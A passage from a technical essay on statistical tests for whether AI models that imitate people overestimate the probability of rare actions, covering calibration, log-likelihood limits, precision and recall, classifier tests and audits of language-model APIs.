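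The decisions don't have to be independent if each context includes all the earlier decisions that affect the next one. The difference between the outcome and q then averages zero at every step, and the variances can still be summed. If the imitator sees each email without its author's history, having many decisions from few people is a problem again.

By the rule of three, an expected count of 3 is enough to reject the imitator's probabilities if people never take the action. The tester can reach that count with fewer contexts by selecting those where the imitator gives the action a higher probability. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, it takes 3,000 contexts, while at 1 in a million it takes 3 million. Selecting contexts by q is valid if the tester does so without looking at what people did, but the result then applies only to the selected contexts.

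### Errors that cancel

A correct total can hide large errors in opposite directions. Suppose the imitator's expected count of 40 insults matches the record exactly, but the customers fall into two groups:

| | Expected from the imitator | Observed in people | Overestimation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer was abusive | 5 | 35 | 0.14 |
| Customer was polite | 35 | 5 | 7 |
| All customers | 40 | 40 | 1 |

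People mostly insult customers who insult them first. The imitator insults customers at nearly the same rate whether or not they insult it first, and it insults polite customers seven times as often as people do.

The remedy is to compare predicted and actual counts in many overlapping groups, for instance by topic, time of day or length of conversation. Multicalibration requires predictions to match outcomes in every group of a large collection, and at every level of predicted probability within each group. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea from groups to tests of any kind. In the basic version, described in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), a test receives one case with one outcome, which is either real or drawn from the model's predicted probability. The model passes if every test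 in a chosen class accepts real and simulated outcomes at rates that differ by at most ε.

Using a test that accepts when "the customer was polite and the reply was an insult" amounts to comparing expected with observed insults for one group, polite customers. In Dwork and colleagues' stricter versions, tests have more access to the model, so they can also select cases by the range its prediction falls in. The definition avoids the impossibility results because it requires only that the available tests cannot refute the probabilities, not that the probabilities are true. An imitator that gives A and B 50 percent each passes in both worlds unless some test in the class can distinguish the two halves.

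For rare actions, ε has the same problem as total variation distance. In example (a), any test accepts real and simulated outcomes at rates that differ by at most 0.00000099, so the imitator passes with ε = 0.000001. To check the probabilities of rare actions, a tester has to compare the counts in each group by their ratio.

Checking more groups requires more data mainly because each group needs enough of its own. With the Bonferroni correction for 1,000 groups, rejecting the imitator in a group where people never take the action requires an expected count of about 10 instead of 3. If the imitator's probability is 1 in a million and the smallest of the 1,000 groups contains 1 percent of decisions, the whole record must contain about 990 million decisions. Dividing the record by every combination of 20 yes-or-no features would create about a million groups. If they were equally large, the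 record would need to contain around 18 trillion decisions.

### Reliability curves for small probabilities

A reliability curve sorts predictions into bins by size and plots the average prediction in each bin against how often the event happened. The usual bins are ten percentage points wide, so every rare action falls into the lowest one. Logarithmic bins, each covering a factor of ten, separate small probabilities of different sizes. The table shows results for a hypothetical imitator with a million predictions in each bin.

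| Predicted probability | Expected | Observed | Ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 2,900 | 1.03 | 1.00 to 1.07 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 1.25 | 1.10 to 1.42 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 6.3 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 0 | unknown | above 0.8 |

The imitator overestimates more as its probabilities get smaller, which an ordinary calibration curve would not show. The last row has too few predictions to be reliable, because each successive bin needs ten times as many predictions as the one before to reach the same precision.

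The imitator makes a prediction for every possible action in each context, so there can be far more predictions than decisions. When the actions are whole replies, there are too many to list, but the tester can sample replies from the imitator in the recorded contexts and calculate q for each. To estimate the expected count for a bin, the tester multiplies the share of sampled replies that fall into it by the number of human decisions. The observed count is the number of human replies whose q falls into the same bin.

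This can reveal spurious actions that nobody has thought of. If the imitator of example (b) spreads its spurious probability over a million actions at 1 in 10 billion each, those actions all fall in one or two neighbouring bins, with a total probability of 1 in 10,000. If the imitator's probabilities were right, about three of 30,000 human actions would fall there, but none will if the actions people actually take all have much higher values of q. However, LeBrun and colleagues found that language models give real rare sentences too little probability, which would move human replies into the same low bins, and the two errors could then cancel.

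### Chess, where positions repeat

Every game of chess starts from the same position, and millions of players follow the same first few moves. For *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) assembled about 5.2 billion games played on the website Lichess between 2013 and 2023. A position reached in 1 percent of them has occurred about 52 million times. A move that people choose there one time in a million should appear about 52 times, which is enough to estimate its probability to within about 30 percent.

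Exact repeats quickly become rare as a game goes on. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) measured how often a strong player's decision in the test data also appeared in the training data, with the same player making the same move in the same position. Such matches made up 34.6 percent of decisions in the first ten half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) but only 0.7 percent after the twentieth.

No published work on human-move models seems to use these repetitions to check small probabilities. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the original Maia, and since then the standard measure has been how often the model's most probable move is the one the player made. Maia-3 reaches 57.1 percent, and *CHSM8* (October 2026) describes it as the current state of the art. But an imitator could make every one-in-a-million move 100 times too likely without changing its most probable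 move. Monroe and colleagues also exclude the first ten moves of each game from their main test because models can easily memorise them. This exclusion removes most of the positions that recur.

Other measures are also insensitive to rare moves. Siu and Istead report the average probability that a model gives to the move played, which depends mostly on common moves. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo and Rautureau (2026) object that move-matching penalises natural human variation, and propose a measure based on Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it stays finite even for actions that people never take. In example (b), it would be only about 0.00003 nats.

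*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) checks calibration by plotting the models' accuracy against the probability they gave their top move, and finds that this probability predicts accuracy well. But the plot can't cover rare moves, because the top move's probability can't be very low. In a position with 30 legal moves, for example, it is always at least 1 in 30.

*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) describes a model that also uses the previous moves and the clock, and states that blunders are "systematically underpredicted". It argues that the model favours the most common move, which is usually sensible. But a perfect imitator would also rank a sensible move first in a position where players blunder 5 percent of the time. To test the claim, one would add up the probabilities that the model gives to all possible blunders and compare the total with the number of blunders played. *Assessing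 Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) made this kind of comparison for a very crude imitator that picks legal moves at random, and found that people blundered less often than it would.

Carlson's data nearly provides a test of the probabilities Maia-3 gives to unlikely moves. In 1.56 million decisions, strong players chose a move outside the model's 16 most probable 2,436 times, or 0.16 percent of the time. The test also needs the total probability Maia-3 gives to moves outside its top 16, averaged over all the decisions. If that average were 1.6 percent, the model would overestimate the overall frequency of these moves tenfold. The human count is large enough to measure the ratio of predicted to observed frequency to within about 4 percent.

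A fuller test would take common opening positions from games played after the model's training data ends. For each occurrence, the tester would enter the players' ratings and any other inputs, calculate q for every legal move, and compare the total probabilities with the counts of moves played in logarithmic bins. The tester would first have to clean the record, because Carlson found that engines and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76 to 98 percent of the raw data for players rated above 3000, though the data for ordinary club players was almost free of engines. A good result would still be weak evidence of accuracy in later positions, because a model can memorize the frequencies of common opening moves.

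### Many people or many contexts

Outside chess, a tester can create repetitions by showing the same written context to several people. Using two people per context makes it easy to tell whether people choose at random or the context determines their choice. If each person picks between two equally likely actions at random, a pair agrees half the time, and ten pairs all agree only about once in 1,000 times. If the context determines the choice, every pair agrees.

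For rare actions, the best design depends on whether the tester wants to estimate the overall rate or find out whether the action is concentrated in a few contexts. Suppose people take an action 10 percent of the time in 1 percent of contexts and never elsewhere, which gives an overall rate of 1 in 1,000, and the tester can collect 100,000 answers. Asking one person in each of 100,000 contexts gives about 100 occurrences, with a standard deviation of 10. This is a good estimate of the overall rate, but it doesn't show whether the action is concentrated. Asking 1,000 people in each of 100 contexts has a 37 percent chance of including no context where people take the action. If it does include one, about 100 of the 1,000 people there will take the action, which makes the concentration obvious.

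Asking two people in each of 50,000 contexts keeps most of both advantages. The standard deviation rises only from 10 to 10.5, and both people will take the action in about five contexts. If the rate were 1 in 1,000 everywhere, we would expect only 0.05 such contexts. Pairs don't help when the action is extremely rare in every context, because two people will almost never both take it.

Having many people respond to the same context is most useful when the imitator gives the action a high probability there. If the imitator gives an insult a 1 percent probability in reply to a particular email, 300 people answering that email without an insult are enough to reject the figure. Starting with the emails where the imitator gives an insult the highest probability tests the largest possible overestimates first. However, people who know they are in a study may be more polite than they would be at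 work.

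## Why held-out log-likelihood misses overestimated rare actions

Developers usually judge an imitator by its held-out log-likelihood, which needs only one human action per context. They set some human decisions aside before training, look up the probability that the trained imitator gives to each recorded action, and average the logarithms:

held-out log-likelihood = (1/n) × Σ ln q(aᵢ | xᵢ)

With the sign reversed, this is the loss that language-model developers report, often in the form of perplexity. The expected value of the log-likelihood is

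−H(p) − KL(p‖q)

Here H(p) is the entropy of human behaviour, the average of −ln p(a) over the actions people take. It measures how unpredictable people are. A perfect imitator would score −H(p) on average, and any other imitator would score lower by KL(p‖q).

### What a spurious action costs

Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* that log-likelihood cannot detect when a model produces actions that people never take, because those actions never appear in the evaluation data. Giving them probability lowers the score only by leaving less for the actions people do take.

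This cost is easy to calculate. Suppose the imitator behaves like people except for a share ε of its probability, which it distributes according to some other distribution s:

q(a) = (1 − ε) × p(a) + ε × s(a)

Since s(a) is never negative, q(a) is at least (1 − ε) × p(a). The imitator therefore loses at most −ln(1 − ε) nats on any human action, which is the 0.0001 nats given earlier for example (b). The loss is the same whether the spurious actions are harmless or catastrophic.

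Overestimating the harmful action in example (a) can even improve the score. The imitator makes the action 100 times too likely, so it scores ln 100, or 4.6 nats, higher than a perfect imitator whenever a person takes the action, and only about 0.000001 nats lower on every other decision. If a record of a million decisions contained one deletion of backups, this imitator would outscore a perfect one.

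### The unknown entropy

Some human actions are much easier to predict than others, so ln q(a) varies from one action to the next. If its standard deviation is 2 nats, the 95 percent margin of error for its average over n human actions is 1.96 × 2/√n. In example (b), overestimation lowers the average by 0.0001 nats, and the margin shrinks to that size at about 1.5 billion actions. In example (a), the average falls by 0.00000094 nats, and the margin takes about 17 trillion actions to shrink that far. Testers who can describe the rare actions can count how often they occur instead, which takes only 30,000 decisions for (b) and three million for (a).

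Even 1.5 billion actions would not reveal the error, because we don't know the entropy of people's actions. Suppose the measured loss is 3.0001 nats. If the entropy is 3 nats, the imitator might have the spurious actions of example (b). If it is 3.0001 nats, the imitator is perfect, and if it is 2.5 nats, the imitator is poor. Franca and Tong (2026) conclude in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that nobody can estimate the entropy of whole texts from samples of a feasible size without strong assumptions about the texts' structure.

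A tester who doesn't know the entropy can compare the imitator's average loss on human actions with its average loss on its own samples. The two have the same expected value if q = p. Suppose that each spurious action in example (b) has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, which is a loss of 23 nats, and that the average loss on human actions is 3 nats. The spurious actions then raise the average loss on the imitator's samples by about 0.002 nats, and detecting that difference takes about 4 million human actions. The comparison can fail if the imitator also gives real rare actions too little probability, because this raises the loss on human actions and the two increases can cancel.

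### Comparing two imitators

When two imitators are scored on the same human actions, the entropy cancels:

difference in expected score = KL(p‖q₂) − KL(p‖q₁)

Gao, Sun and Su (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, use this cancellation to put confidence intervals on the difference between two models. They prove that only KL in this direction allows it, among a broad family of divergences based on the ratio of p to q. Much of the noise also cancels, because the same actions are hard to predict for both imitators. If the difference between their log-probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, about 4 million actions are enough to resolve an average difference of 0.0001 nats.

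The method requires both imitators to give every human action some probability. A truncated imitator gives some human actions zero probability, and a single one of these brings its score to minus infinity. Developers have to score the imitator without truncation, so they are not scoring the system they deploy.

A better score also doesn't mean fewer spurious actions. An imitator with no spurious actions might lose 0.001 nats because it slightly misestimates the probabilities of common actions, and it would then score worse than the imitator in example (b).

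Aiyer and colleagues describe a more suitable guarantee, under which a tester can choose from two imitators one whose total variation distance from people is at most three times that of the other, plus a small allowance. The number of human actions needed does not depend on how many actions are possible. The tester can, for example, find the set of actions to which the first imitator gives a higher probability than the second does, then check which imitator better predicts how often people's actions fall in that set. Unlike log-likelihood, this test can penalize an imitator for giving probability to actions that people don't take. If the second imitator were a copy of the first without its spurious actions, the set would contain exactly those actions, and 30,000 human decisions outside it would be enough to reject the first. Two separately trained imitators will also disagree about many ordinary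 actions, which makes a small share of spurious actions much harder to detect. With an allowance of 1 in 10,000, the general guarantee requires on the order of 100 million human actions.

### A model that produces 99 percent noise

Researchers have known about this weakness for over a decade. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) includes an argument by van den Oord and Dambre about models that generate images. If an excellent model is mixed with noise so that 99 percent of the images are noise, the mixture still gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives it. Its log-likelihood therefore falls by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats per image. The scores of different models can differ by thousands of nats even for images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the mixture could outscore a model whose every sample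 looks better.

If the other 99 percent consists of stored training images instead of noise, nearly every sample looks real, and the score again changes by at most 4.6 nats. Theis and colleagues conclude that log-likelihood and the appearance of samples are largely independent.

The argument depends on the length of the action. A loss of 4.6 nats would be obvious for a choice between a few buttons, but spread over a reply of 1,000 tokens, it is 0.0046 nats per token. Over the same reply, the loss in example (b) would be one ten-millionth of a nat per token.

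Theis and colleagues add that the mixture can still work well in applications. Part of a real image almost certainly did not come from the noise, so the mixture uses the excellent model to fill in the rest. A similar imitator would behave well whenever it continued something a person had started, so a tester who always starts from human text could miss all its failures.

Aiyer and colleagues have since proved that log-likelihood cannot reliably pick the imitator with the smallest total variation distance from human behavior, or even one whose distance is within a constant factor of the smallest. It can if at least one candidate's probabilities are all within a small percentage of the human ones. But such an imitator has no spurious actions, so a tester who assumes that one is among the candidates has already assumed much of what the test is meant to check.

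### What log-likelihood does control

Log-likelihood is much better at penalising underestimates. If people take an action and the imitator gives it almost no probability, the loss on that action is very large. Chen and colleagues measure this kind of error with the coverage profile, the share of human actions that the imitator underestimates by a factor of N or more:

Cov_N = probability, for an action a drawn from p, that p(a)/q(a) ≥ N

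KL(p‖q) is the average of ln(p/q), while the coverage profile describes how often that logarithm is large. The two are related by

Cov_N ≤ KL(p‖q) / ln(N/e)

for any N above e, which is about 2.72. To see why, consider the quantity ln(p/q) + q/p − 1. It is never negative, and its average over human actions is at most KL(p‖q). Wherever p/q is at least N, it is greater than ln N − 1, which equals ln(N/e). These actions therefore cannot make up more than KL(p‖q)/ln(N/e) of the total. If the KL divergence is 0.1 nats, for example, at most 1.7 percent of human actions can be underestimated a thousandfold.

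Training often achieves better coverage than this bound implies. Suppose people take some action once in 100 million decisions, and it is missing from a record of a million decisions. An imitator that copies the recorded frequencies gives it a probability of zero. KL(p‖q) is then infinite, but the share of human actions that the imitator underestimates is only 1 in 100 million. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that coverage improves faster with more data than cross-entropy does. For some simple language models, KL(p‖q) grows in proportion to the length of the text, while coverage hardly depends on length. The result assumes that the model could represent the true distribution exactly, which is doubtful for human behaviour.

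In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, where they knew the true distribution, KL(p‖q) fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The coverage profile contains p(a), so it generally can't be calculated for human data. They therefore propose choosing between saved versions of a model by a tournament. For each version, the tester finds the other version that most often gives the recorded actions at least N times as much probability, then keeps the version for which this happens least often.

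Coverage measures how much the imitator underestimates probabilities, but overestimates are what make an optimiser dangerous. The imitator in example (b) has perfect coverage for every N above 1.0001. The model that produces 99 percent noise has perfect coverage for every N above 100, since it never underestimates an action's probability by more than a factor of 100. To measure overestimates, we would have to draw actions from q and find the share for which q(a)/p(a) is at least N. Drawing the actions is easy, but we would still need p(a) for each of them.

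### Scoring the imitator's own samples

One substitute for p is a second language model. Researchers who work on diffusion language models, which write many tokens in parallel, often generate text and calculate its perplexity under an existing model such as GPT-2. Franca and Tong show that the expected loss in this test is

H(q) + KL(q‖scorer)

The KL term now has the imitator first, so it penalises text to which the scorer assigns low probability. But the test also rewards low entropy, and a model would get the best possible result by always writing the scorer's most probable text.

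Franca and Tong showed how badly this can go wrong by building four text generators that involve no training. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order and produces the same nonsense every time. Its output had a perplexity of 19.6, better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, and close to the 17.1 of real web text.

If we can read the imitator's probabilities, we can subtract H(q) and keep only KL(q‖scorer). This removes the reward for repetition but still compares the imitator with another model instead of with people. If the scorer gives the spurious actions in example (b) a hundredth of the probability the imitator does, they add only about 0.0005 nats to the KL. If both models learned from similar text and spread their probability in the same way, the spurious actions add nothing to it.

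Franca and Tong also propose a measure that uses no pretrained scorer. They fit one compression program to real text and another to generated text, then measure how many extra bits each needs to encode the other's text. This measure checks both directions and rejected all four artificial generators. But it is an average, so nonsense in one sample out of 10,000 would barely change it.

### Other scoring rules

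Log-likelihood is one of many proper scoring rules, scores that are best in expectation when the forecast equals the true distribution. Another is the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome (1 for the action taken and 0 for all others). Its expected shortfall is Σ(p(a) − q(a))². In example (b) this shortfall is at most 2 in 100 million, so the Brier score is even less sensitive to spurious actions than log-likelihood.

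Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that changing the rule does not solve the problem. If we mix a share λ of another distribution into a perfect forecast, the expected score gets worse by at most

λ/(1 − λ) × C

where C is how much worse the perfect forecast would score than the other distribution if the other distribution were true. For any rule with finite expected scores, the loss therefore shrinks to zero along with λ, even if the added distribution has a completely different tail. This includes rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes. Such weights can make C larger, but for any fixed rule there are still tail errors too small for the score to show.

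*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) discusses requiring good results under several scoring rules at once as a possible improvement, but argues that this offers little advantage. Scoring rules are mainly useful for ranking imperfect forecasts, which a pass-or-fail check of the tail cannot do.

### Precision and recall

Researchers who evaluate image and text generators often replace the single score with two, precision and recall. Under the usual definitions, given in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), precision is the probability that the model's output is something the real distribution can produce, and recall is the probability that a real example is something the model can produce. An imitator's precision is therefore one minus the total probability it assigns to spurious actions.

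The table compares these measures for the two running examples and for an imitator that copies people 1 percent of the time and otherwise does things no person would do.

| | Example (a) | Example (b) | 99 percent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of expected log-likelihood, nats | 0.00000094 | 0.0001 | 4.6 |
| Human actions underestimated at least 1,000-fold | none | none | none |
| Imitator's actions overestimated at least 10-fold | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
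| Precision | 100% | 99.99% | 1% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Precision misses the error in example (a) because people do sometimes delete the backups. A more detailed version, the precision–recall curve, compares probabilities instead of asking only whether they are zero. For each factor λ, it calculates

precision at λ = Σ min(λ × p(a), q(a))

This equals one minus the amount by which the imitator's probability exceeds λ times the human rate. At λ = 10, the imitator in example (a) gets 0.9999991. The overestimate lowers the curve, but by less than one in a million.

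All these definitions contain p, so researchers estimate precision from samples. They convert each real and generated example into a list of numbers, and usually count a generated example as realistic if it lies close enough to a real one. This can work badly even in simple cases. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) found that the best versions of this method at the time could fail to detect that two distributions were identical.

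Later versions have not solved the problem. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such measures on artificial data where they knew what a sensible measure should show. Every measure failed many of the checks, and none was suitable for deciding whether a model is good in absolute terms. In one check that is particularly relevant to rare actions, the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others, and none of the measures handled this properly. A reply that says "delete" where a person would say "keep" may differ from real replies in much the same way.

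Estimates of precision and recall can also be far from their strict definitions. Verine and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, a small language model, to write stories by maximising log-likelihood. Its estimated precision was 81 percent and its estimated recall 9 percent. By the strict definition, its recall was 100 percent, because a softmax gives every story some probability. The estimate was lower because it relies on a limited sample, where very improbable stories don't appear. Another training method raised estimated precision to 99 percent but lowered estimated recall to 0.2 percent, so high precision may only mean that the model produces a few safe stories.

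In principle, precision is much easier to measure than log-likelihood, because the samples come from the imitator. If a tester could recognise spurious actions without error, 30,000 samples from the imitator of example (b) would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But spurious actions are hard to distinguish from real actions that are missing from the record. With the earlier record of 100,000 demonstrations and a missing mass of 4 percent, 100,000 samples from the imitator would include about 4,000 actions outside the record, of which only about ten would be spurious. A method that wrongly rejected even 1 percent of the real new actions would produce about 40 false alarms, or four for every spurious action it could find.

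## Discriminators and what they can detect

A tester can train a classifier, called a discriminator, to predict whether an action came from a person or the imitator, instead of choosing a score in advance. If no classifier can beat guessing, the distributions of human and imitator actions are the same.

### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the standard procedure:

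1. Collect equal numbers of human and imitator actions, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training half and a test half.
3. Train a classifier on the training half to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test half.
5. Compare the accuracy with chance.

If contexts vary, the imitator acts in the same contexts as the people, and the classifier receives both the context and the action. When p = q, the classifier's expected accuracy is 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n test actions. With 10,000 test actions, an accuracy above 50.8 percent is enough to reject p = q at the 5 percent level.

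The classifier learns which features matter, which can make the test very sensitive. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network to distinguish machine-learning papers on Bayesian methods from those on deep learning. With 216 test examples, their test detected the difference every time, while six other tests did so between 3 and 95 percent of the time. A more flexible classifier can find subtler differences, but it needs more training data, which leaves less for testing.

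One of their experiments shows why such sensitivity may not extend to rare actions. They compared a normal distribution with a Student's t-distribution, which has much heavier tails, with the same mean and variance for both. Extreme values can be any number of times more likely under the t-distribution, but the tails contribute too few samples to tell the two apart, so a test has to rely on the peaks, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab note.

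### What an ideal classifier would show

With equal numbers of human and imitator actions, the ideal classifier gives action a the following probability of being human:

D(a) = p(a) / (p(a) + q(a))

D gives every overestimation ratio, since q(a)/p(a) = (1 − D(a))/D(a). For the harmful action in example (a), D is 0.0099, so the classifier would assign a 99 percent probability that a deletion of the backups came from the imitator. Estimating a ratio of probabilities without estimating either one separately is called density-ratio estimation. The two samples can differ in size. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that the classifier's odds then equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by a known constant, and bases its test on the classifier's probabilities instead of its accuracy.

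Accuracy discards most of this information. The ideal classifier always names the more likely source, so it is right with probability

½ × Σ max(p(a), q(a)) = ½ + ½ × (total variation distance)

An ideal classifier's accuracy is 50.00005 percent in example (a) and 50.005 percent in example (b), where the imitator puts 1 in 10,000 of its probability on spurious actions. With 100 million test actions, the excess over 50 percent in example (b) equals one standard deviation of the measured accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the power of the test, its chance of detecting a real difference, implies that 80 percent power takes about 620 million test actions, half of them human, even with an ideal classifier.

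Nearly all of the noise comes from the classifier's guesses about ordinary actions, which it can't identify as human or imitated. A tester who already knows the spurious region can ignore those guesses. The imitator enters the region about once in 10,000 samples. By the rule of three, if 30,000 human decisions all fall outside the region, the tester can reject that rate for people.

### Finding the region

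Suppose the training half contains a million imitator actions, of which about 100 are spurious. If all 100 are replies in no known language, a classifier can probably learn to recognise such replies. But if the imitator spreads its spurious probability evenly over a million unrelated actions, seeing 100 of them doesn't help a classifier recognise the rest. A classifier that memorised those 100 would recognise only one in 10,000 future spurious actions, which is one in 100 million of all the imitator's actions.

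Learning the region also barely reduces the classifier's training loss. With the usual log loss, a classifier that always outputs 50 percent has an average loss of 0.693 nats, and the ideal classifier for example (b) lowers this by only 0.000035 nats. Small accidental differences in common actions can easily have a larger effect on the loss.

If the classifier finds a candidate region, the tester has to check it against fresh human decisions, because a rare human action missing from the training half looks just like a spurious one. If the imitator enters the region once in 10,000 actions, the tester needs three million human decisions, none of them in the region, to show that people enter it at most a hundredth as often, and no number of decisions can show that people never enter it.

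The same limit applies to ratios read from the classifier's output. In example (a), a training half with a million actions from each source contains about one deletion by the imitator and has a 99 percent chance of containing no deletions by people. The classifier's estimate for deletions then depends mostly on how it generalises from other actions, so it may be a good guess but doesn't measure how often people delete backups.

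A tester can check in advance what a test is likely to miss. *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) describes such a check for four tests, including the classifier test. The researchers split real data in two, altered one part, and worked out how many samples each test needed to detect the change. For an imitator, the tester could replace 1 in 10,000 actions in half of a human record with nonsense. If the classifier can't detect these planted actions, its failure to detect similar errors by the imitator is little evidence that there are none.

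### Tests of whether two language models are the same

Much of the recent work on comparing language distributions is about how customers who pay for access to a well-known model can tell whether they are getting that model or a cheaper version. In the experiments, researchers know the true answer, so they can measure each test's power.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a kernel test, which needs no trained classifier. A kernel is a function k that measures how similar two replies are. The test estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

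MMD = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

If k is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise, this amounts to counting pairs of identical replies, and a small sample of long replies may contain none. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two replies have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4 percent against compressed or watermarked models. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test flagged 11 of the 31 commercial services offering Llama models that they checked.

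This kernel compares only how often each token occurs at each position, so it would pass the robot arm that turns its joints in opposite directions. Other kernels can detect any difference given enough samples, though they may need far more of them.

A small share of spurious actions is hard for any kernel test to detect. If a share ε of the replies comes from another distribution, the squared MMD is ε² times what it would be if all of them did. The noise in its estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so the number needed grows as 1/ε². If 10 replies were enough to detect an imitator that produced only nonsense, detecting nonsense in 1 reply out of 10,000 would take about a billion replies.

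Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, come closest to measuring power on an imitator like the one in example (b). They consider a dishonest provider that answers a share of queries with a substitute model. For each of 100 prompts, they draw one reply from the provider and 100 from the genuine model, then rank the provider's reply among the 100 by how typical its tokens are for the genuine model. If the models are identical, all ranks are equally likely.

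The table gives the average power as the substituted share rises from 0 to 100 percent. The false-alarm rate is 5 percent, so a power near 0.05 means the test detected almost nothing.

| Genuine model and its substitute | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, with a hidden prompt that removes safeguards | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Llama, compressed to 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, compressed to 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
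| Gemma, compressed to 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gemma, compressed to 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Even the best result is far from what example (b) requires. If power jumped from zero to one at a single spurious share, an average power of 0.89 would put the jump at 11 percent, about 1,000 times the share of 1 in 10,000 in example (b). At that lower share, 100 replies have a 99 percent chance of including no spurious ones, so no test's power could be much higher than its false-alarm rate.

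The rank test suits the human problem in another way. As *DiFR* (2025) notes, it requires access to one model's probabilities, while the kernel test needs only samples from both. A tester can substitute people for the provider, with one action per context, and use the imitator as the model whose probabilities are available. But the spurious actions in example (b) change the share of human actions below any given rank by at most 1 in 10,000. Zhu and colleagues' statistic adds up deviations over all ranks, so it would need on the order of 100 million human decisions to detect a change that small.

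Comparing two models is much easier when a tester can read the probabilities of both, which isn't possible with people. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send a model the single letter "x" and compare the average log-probabilities of its first output token. They score tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a set of mostly small changes to five models, their method scored 0.915, while the kernel test scored 0.670 and cost about a thousand times as much.

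Choosing the right inputs can partly replace this access. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With the sampling temperature at its minimum, a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Their test uses only output tokens, yet it reached an AUC of 0.9, while the next-best method of this kind reached 0.61 at the same cost. People have no temperature setting, but a tester can still choose contexts in which they and the imitator are likely to differ.

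Changing a model usually shifts many common probabilities at once, which makes the change easier for these tests to detect. For example, Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code and could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. Someone looking for rare-action errors may not have this advantage, because an imitator could have a serious error in one rare action but otherwise match people. Real imitators also differ from people in many harmless ways, so a very sensitive test would reject all of them without showing whether any rare action is badly wrong.

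### Limits from the discriminator's capacity

More samples do not help if the discriminator is too simple to represent the difference between imitated and real behavior. Researchers have studied this problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator trains until the discriminator can do little better than guess.

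Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a generator can fool a discriminator by repeating m memorised real examples. A discriminator with n parameters can represent only a limited number of substantially different tests. If m is large enough, the memorised examples give nearly the same average as the full distribution on every one of these tests. Ignoring constants, an m of about n log n/ε² is enough to keep the difference below ε. Giving the discriminator more real examples doesn't help it detect the memorisation.

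Such a generator leaves out most possible actions, but it also overestimates the probability of some rare ones. If it memorises a million human decisions and one of them is an action with a human probability of 1 in 100 million, it will repeat that action with a probability of 1 in a million, which gives an overestimation ratio of 100, as in example (a).

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, checked whether trained GANs had this problem by looking for duplicates among generated images. If a generator can produce N equally likely images, a sample of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. They used software to find the most similar pairs of generated faces and inspected them by eye. For two types of GAN, a batch of about 400 faces contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that each could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces,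 fewer than the 200,000-plus images in the training set. In a rough experiment, diversity grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator, as the theory had suggested.

Arora and Zhang also found the same pattern of noise in 43 of 900 bedroom images generated by these GANs. The generator still assigned about 5 percent of its probability to obvious errors after training against a discriminator. Those networks were weak by current standards, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a modern imitator would fail.

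Counting duplicates works because it examines two images at once. *Graph-based Discriminators* (Livni and Mansour, 2019) proves that for any class of single-example discriminators with bounded capacity, there are two distributions that the class cannot tell apart but a test on pairs can. Pairs help little in example (b) if the spurious probability is spread over a million actions, because two samples would almost never contain the same spurious action.

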